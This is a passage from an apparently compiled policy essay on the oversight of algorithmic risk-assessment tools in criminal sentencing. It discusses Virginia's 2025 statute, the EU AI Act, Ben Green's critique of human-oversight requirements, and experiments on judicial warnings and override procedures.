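A state could shorten such delays by deciding in advance when to suspend a tool and what officers should do without it. For example, it might require a pause if the reoffending rate in any risk category differed from the prediction by more than ten percentage points, after allowing for chance. This rule would detect an outdated tool. It might miss a software error like the Dutch one, which raised some people's scores and lowered others', so the agency would also need to test the program after every change.

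### Guidance and binding rules

Most of these checks appear in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a guide for American agencies from a nonpartisan task force chaired by a former chief justice of Texas. It calls for testing by experts who work for neither the vendor nor the agency, regular reporting of results by demographic group, and a formal reassessment at least once a year. It also recommends that contracts give agencies the right to audit a system and to cancel the contract. Under the guide, a system that sentenced people without the possibility of substantial human review would be unacceptable unless the agency could correct that problem.

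The Council on Criminal Justice's guide is thorough, but agencies may ignore it, and the Council invites them to adapt the recommendations to their circumstances. Small agencies may lack the experts the guide calls for, and the Council does not say who should help them. The guide also covers only AI, which it defines as automated systems that produce predictions or recommendations. A points table that an officer adds up on paper might fall outside that definition, although it could have the same faults as a computer program.

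The US Justice Department's December 2024 report on AI in criminal justice is also advisory, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it the following month. In the United States, a check becomes compulsory when a statute, a court ruling or a contract requires it. Federal law requires yearly reviews of the prison tool PATTERN, for example, and Tennessee requires presentence reports to use a validated tool. A court or probation department that buys a commercial tool can make the council's recommendations binding on the vendor by writing them into the contract.

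European data protection law already required the Dutch probation service to assess the privacy risks of its four risk tools, but it had not done so. The European Union's AI Act would add stricter requirements for high-risk systems, including periodic evaluation. The inspectorate believes that OxRec is such a system, and that most of the requirements will apply to it from August 2030 because it was already in use. The probation service had not prepared for them, reasoning that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning from new data. The inspectorate replied that the Act's definition does not require a system to keep learning. Legal scholars have since used OxRec as an example to examine where ordinary statistics end and AI begins (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*).

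## Rules that keep the judge responsible

Audits and software tests check the tool, but they do not determine who is responsible for a sentence. If a faulty score adds a year to Whitcomb's term, the company that wrote the formula, the agency that bought it and the officer who filled in the form all contributed. The law still treats the sentence as the judge's decision, which is fair only if the judge could have done something about the score.

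Keeping the judge responsible for the sentence takes four things. The judge must be free to depart from the score, which in practice means having a real alternative to prison and facing no penalty for ignoring the tool. The judge must understand the score well enough to know when to ignore it. The judge must give reasons for the sentence, including what part the score played. And a higher court must be able to review those reasons and change the sentence. Each of these depends on the others. For example, a judge who does not know that COMPAS leaves out the current charge cannot correct for the omission, and an appeal court cannot review the score's influence if the judge did not record it.

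### Virginia's 2025 statute

In January 2025, Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced a bill in Virginia on the use of AI in criminal cases. According to *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (Pope, 2025), Hayes wanted to prevent over-reliance on tools that often have biases and lack transparency.

An early draft of a bill in the Virginia General Assembly allowed a tool's output to inform a decision but not to be its "sole basis". The draft covered bail, prosecution, parole and several other stages, but not sentencing, which legislators added before passing the bill. The version they passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025), banned decisions made "solely on the basis of" a tool's recommendation or prediction. It also stated that defendants could challenge both the tool and its output on any grounds the law allowed.

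The governor then proposed amendments, and the final law dropped the "solely" wording. Section 19.2-11.14 of the Code of Virginia, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), instead forbids any decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025) described this as clarifying language and reported that the amendments also removed the clause on legal challenges. But the final text keeps a narrower clause, which preserves challenges to the use of a tool's recommendation or prediction but no longer to the use of the tool itself. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025).

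Suppose a judge writes only "High risk, so prison." Under the version of the law that the legislature first passed, the defence could have argued that the decision rested solely on a prediction. That argument is unavailable under the law in force because a human was involved. The statute also requires the judge to "make" the decision, so the defence could still argue that a judge who merely copies a label has not made one.

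The lost wording was weaker than it sounds, though, because a ban on relying "solely" on a score affects only judges who mention nothing else. If the judge had written "High risk and two earlier convictions, so prison," the score would no longer have been the sole basis, even if it had almost entirely determined the sentence. A rule that a human must be involved affects even fewer cases, because Virginia's judges already made the decision and often ignored the tool's advice.

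The statute covers any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and produces recommendations or predictions, at every stage from bail to parole. That may include the state's own points table, although an officer fills it in by hand. But the clause on legal challenges only preserves objections that other law already permits, so if Whitcomb's lawyer had no right to see a secret formula before July 2025, the statute did not create one.

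### The EU's AI Act in court

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by purpose. It bans a few uses and classes others as high-risk, which means developers and users must meet extra requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for courts. The draft, published for comment on 19 May 2026, is not binding.

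| System | Treatment in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Tool that estimates reoffending for a criminal court | High-risk, with no exemption, because it profiles a person |
| Software that drafts judgments for a judge | High-risk |
| Software that suggests an outcome from similar past cases | High-risk |
| Program that checks whether an officer has completed every field of a risk form | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
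| Keyword search of past cases | Generally not high-risk |
| Software that a defence lawyer uses to prepare court filings | Outside the category for judicial tools |

Sentencing software like Malaysia's would probably belong in the third row, since it bases its recommendations on comparable cases. A developer cannot avoid the high-risk class by promising that a judge will review the output. The European Commission treats human oversight as one of the requirements for a high-risk system, and meeting it does not waive the others. Virginia's statute, by contrast, sets no requirements for the tool itself.

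Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, guard against automation bias and disregard the output. Article 26 requires the body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict this right.

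If Whitcomb lived in the EU, he could therefore ask what part the score played in his sentence. Article 86 would not entitle him to the score's weights, so he might still be unable to show that a wrong answer on the form had changed his category.

These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply to sentencing tools from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for such uses to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter but depends on the high-risk classification, which starts to apply on the same date. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that adopted a tool in November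 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the new duties applied.

The same amendments softened a general duty on training. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, but now have to take measures that support this understanding. This makes the separate requirement of competent, trained overseers for high-risk systems more important for judges.

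### Whether a general law suits sentencing

*Sentencing the Brussels Effect* (Mahari and Mazzini, 2025) criticises the Act as a model for other countries. Mahari and Mazzini argue that a single law for every sector fits sentencing badly, creates considerable legal uncertainty, and could hold back useful tools while failing to prevent the harms specific to criminal justice.

The Act's ban on some crime predictions illustrates the uncertainty. Since February 2025, it has been illegal to use AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. The European Commission suggests that the ban does not cover tools for people already convicted, because a conviction is a verifiable fact that links the person to a crime. But COMPAS leaves the current charge out of its risk scores, so on this reading a conviction could make a prediction lawful without being used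 to calculate it. COMPAS does count earlier arrests, which might be enough to make it lawful anyway. The legality of a tool that used only age, housing and employment would be less clear.

The draft guidelines, which appeared six months after Mahari and Mazzini's article, plainly class reoffending tools for criminal courts as high-risk, which answers one of the main questions. A final version could still change this classification, and only courts can give a binding interpretation.

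The Act regulates how well a system works and how people oversee it, but another gap is that it has no rule on whether a high score may lengthen a prison term or only lead to a fuller report, a question Pennsylvania spent ten years on. National law can set such a rule, because classifying a use as high-risk does not make it lawful. Mahari and Mazzini also assume that well-regulated AI can make sentencing fairer and more efficient. In Virginia, however, the tool reduced neither incarceration nor reoffending, which is a reason to worry less about regulation discouraging such tools.

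Judges in Europe also have older guidance from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its commission on the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018. Under the charter's principle of "user control", judges should be able to review the data behind a result and remain free to depart from that result. The charter also recommends extreme caution about profiling individuals in criminal cases. It is not binding, so a defendant would need some other law to enforce these principles.

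The table compares the three sets of legal rules on the four parts of accountability.

| | *Loomis* (Wisconsin) | Virginia's statute | EU AI Act, once in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to decide otherwise | The score may not decide the sentence | A human must be involved | The overseer must be able to disregard the output |
| Understanding | Five written warnings | No provision | Design requirements and trained overseers |
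| Reasons | The judge must name other factors that support the sentence | No provision | An explanation on request |
| Review by a higher court | Ordinary appeal | Whatever other law permits | Left mainly to national law |

All three protect the judge's power to decide otherwise, which judges mostly had already. They differ much more on understanding and reasons.

### Whether people can oversee a tool

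Ben Green, one of the two researchers behind the online pretrial experiment with 554 people, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage such oversight. He found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies then make faulty tools look acceptable.

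The second flaw is that human oversight gives an agency a reason to keep a tool without fixing it. When critics object that the tool is inaccurate or biased, the agency replies that the tool only advises and that a human makes the decision. When a bad score leads to a bad decision, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to notice. Green sees *Loomis* as an example. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged serious doubts about COMPAS but allowed its use, trusting judges to use their discretion.

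The same assumption now appears in much of American AI policy. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) says human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in government, but doubts that it preserves accountability.

Green would have institutions take on more of the oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

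One reply is that judges are less passive than Green's argument implies. Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the recommendations for leniency, and the judge in the Dane County bail trial did better than the tool would have alone. But frequent disagreement is not good oversight if most judges predict worse than the algorithm when they overrule it, as Angelova and colleagues found at bail hearings.

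Judges can consider blame as well as the risk of reoffending. Virginia's judges gave young defendants shorter sentences than the risk tool's advice implied, probably because they thought young people less to blame. A formula that predicts reoffending cannot make that judgement, which is a good reason to require a judge to pass sentence even if no human can improve on the forecast. This argument does not justify using a faulty tool on the ground that a judge will catch its mistakes.

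Institutional oversight can fail too. The Dutch probation service commissioned a validation before it adopted OxRec, then ran the tool with swapped formulas for years. Pennsylvania held repeated rounds of public comment, but its tool was still built on data more than a decade old. Green's proposal would rightly put the burden of proof on the agency, but somebody would still have to check the software after adoption.

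### An experiment on the *Loomis* warnings

Warnings are Wisconsin's main attempt to help judges understand a score. In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested whether these warnings work. They recruited 878 lay people in the United States with jury experience and used fifty past cases in which it was known whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated the chance of reoffending, stated their confidence and decided whether to grant bail. In the main version, they first decided without the machine's prediction and then saw it, with or without Wisconsin's required warnings.

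The warnings changed participants' estimates and their confidence but not their bail decisions, and did not help them better identify the defendants who went on to reoffend. The results were essentially the same when the researchers rewrote the warnings in plain language and added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. The warnings' effect on bail decisions also did not change when the researchers showed the prediction from the start, without asking for a first decision, or when they included more cases of violent crime.

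An estimate can change without changing a yes-or-no decision. If someone would refuse bail to anyone with more than a 50% risk, a warning that lowers the estimate from 70% to 60% does not change the outcome. But a prison term can change by degrees. A judge whose estimate fell by ten points might take two months off a sentence, so warnings could matter more at sentencing than they did in this experiment. Judges also have more experience than jurors and may already know about the weaknesses the warnings describe. Neither possibility is evidence that the warnings work in Wisconsin's courts.

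The researchers then tried stronger measures. Giving participants feedback and paying them for correct answers had only a small effect, which was not statistically significant at the conventional level. Participants followed the advice less when the researchers also added striking graphical warnings. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, a summary of the study, calls this effect counterproductive because people became less likely to follow the advice when it was closer to the truth.

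A warning that made people ignore a tool's advice at random would make their predictions less accurate overall if the tool was right more often than they were. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time in Broward County, so if a warning led someone to reject 20 of its predictions at random, about 13 of those would have been correct. A useful warning has to help the judge tell which scores are likely to be wrong. For example, it might help to tell the judge that the tool counts arrests that did not lead to a conviction, and that this defendant has four. A general warning that "some studies have raised questions" doesn't help, because it applies equally to every defendant.

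### Deciding before seeing the score

A court could instead require the judge to choose a provisional sentence before seeing the score. At Whitcomb's hearing, the probation officer would leave the score out of the presentence report and hand it over separately. The judge would hear both sides, write down a provisional sentence of 14 months, open the score, hear argument about it and pass the final sentence. If that was 20 months, a higher court could see from the record that the judge had probably added six months because of the score, and could decide whether the increase was justified.

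Green reports that deciding before seeing the algorithm's advice can help. This may be why participants in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, a bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, rarely changed their answers, while Green and Chen's participants, who saw the advice first, relied on it heavily.

Keeping a first answer helps only when that answer was better than the advice. A judge who has written "14 months" may be reluctant to change it even when there is good reason to, such as a score showing that Whitcomb is a much safer candidate for probation than he seemed. A judge who disliked the procedure could also look at the score first. Courts would need to test the procedure with real sentencing judges to find out whether its benefits outweigh these problems.

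Another option is to give advice only when it is likely to improve the decision. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports a large experiment in which this worked better than always showing the advice. This approach would be hard to use at sentencing. A program can learn when people tend to predict badly by comparing their predictions with what eventually happened, but no outcome shows that a sentence was right. A defendant could also complain that the judge saw a score in his case but not in his accomplice's.

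### Reasons, disclosure and training

Requiring judges to give written reasons would give a higher court something to review. The requirement should apply whether the judge follows the tool or departs from it. Suppose a judge would disagree with the tool in 60 cases a year and each explanation takes 20 minutes. If only departures needed an explanation, the judge could save 20 hours a year by always following the tool. Green lists written justifications for overrides among the measures that still need evaluation. They may improve decisions by making judges think again, or they may only produce standard phrases.

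A judge's reasons can be honest but incomplete, because people do not always know what influenced them. Those reasons still help others find some mistakes. If a judge explains a longer sentence by citing both a high score and a long criminal record, the defence can point out that the score already includes the record.

A more modest duty would require the judge to disclose in the judgment the score, the version of the tool and whether the score had affected the sentence. This would take a few lines. If the tool later proved faulty, the judgments would show which sentences judges thought the score had affected, which an agency's own records cannot show. The proposal has not been tested, so the argument for it rests on these practical benefits. Disclosure would do little to make the judge's use of the score more accurate.

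Training addresses judges' understanding of the tool directly. Virginia's judges had received almost none when Garrett and Monahan surveyed them, while Pennsylvania allowed six months for it before its tool took effect. Green also considers training unproven. Feedback had only a weak effect on Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants, which is not encouraging, although practising prediction is different from learning which factors a tool includes and omits. The content of training matters as much as the amount. Dutch probation officers heard in a podcast made for them that their own judgment was no better than a coin toss, which could only teach them to defer to the tool.

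A court system could test training without waiting three years for reoffending data. It could randomly choose which judges take a course first, then give all the judges the same fictional files, some with an obvious error in the risk form. The course would have worked if the trained judges found more of the errors without rejecting more of the correct scores.

### Published override rates and appeals

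Courts could also publish how often each judge departs from a tool. Researchers have calculated such rates for Virginia and found wide differences between judges. Publishing them might reveal judges who always or never follow the tool. But a rate does not show whether the departures were justified, and judges might move towards the average to avoid attention.

Published rates of how often each judge departs from the tool would often rest on too few cases for a fair comparison. If a judge departed from the tool in 12 of 40 cases, the rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. A colleague with a true rate of 40% might look no different. Several years of cases would narrow the margin, and a breakdown by the reasons for departing would be more informative than the rate alone. It is not known whether publishing the rates would change how judges use scores,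 so for now this is a proposal.

Appeals have been tested in real sentencing cases but not in experiments. They have worked best when a judge withheld information from the defendant, as in *State v. Walls*, because a higher court can see what the defendant did not receive. They are much less effective when a score had too much influence, because the defence may not have objected at the hearing, as in the Iowa cases, and the only evidence of that influence may be the judge's own statement, as in *Loomis*.
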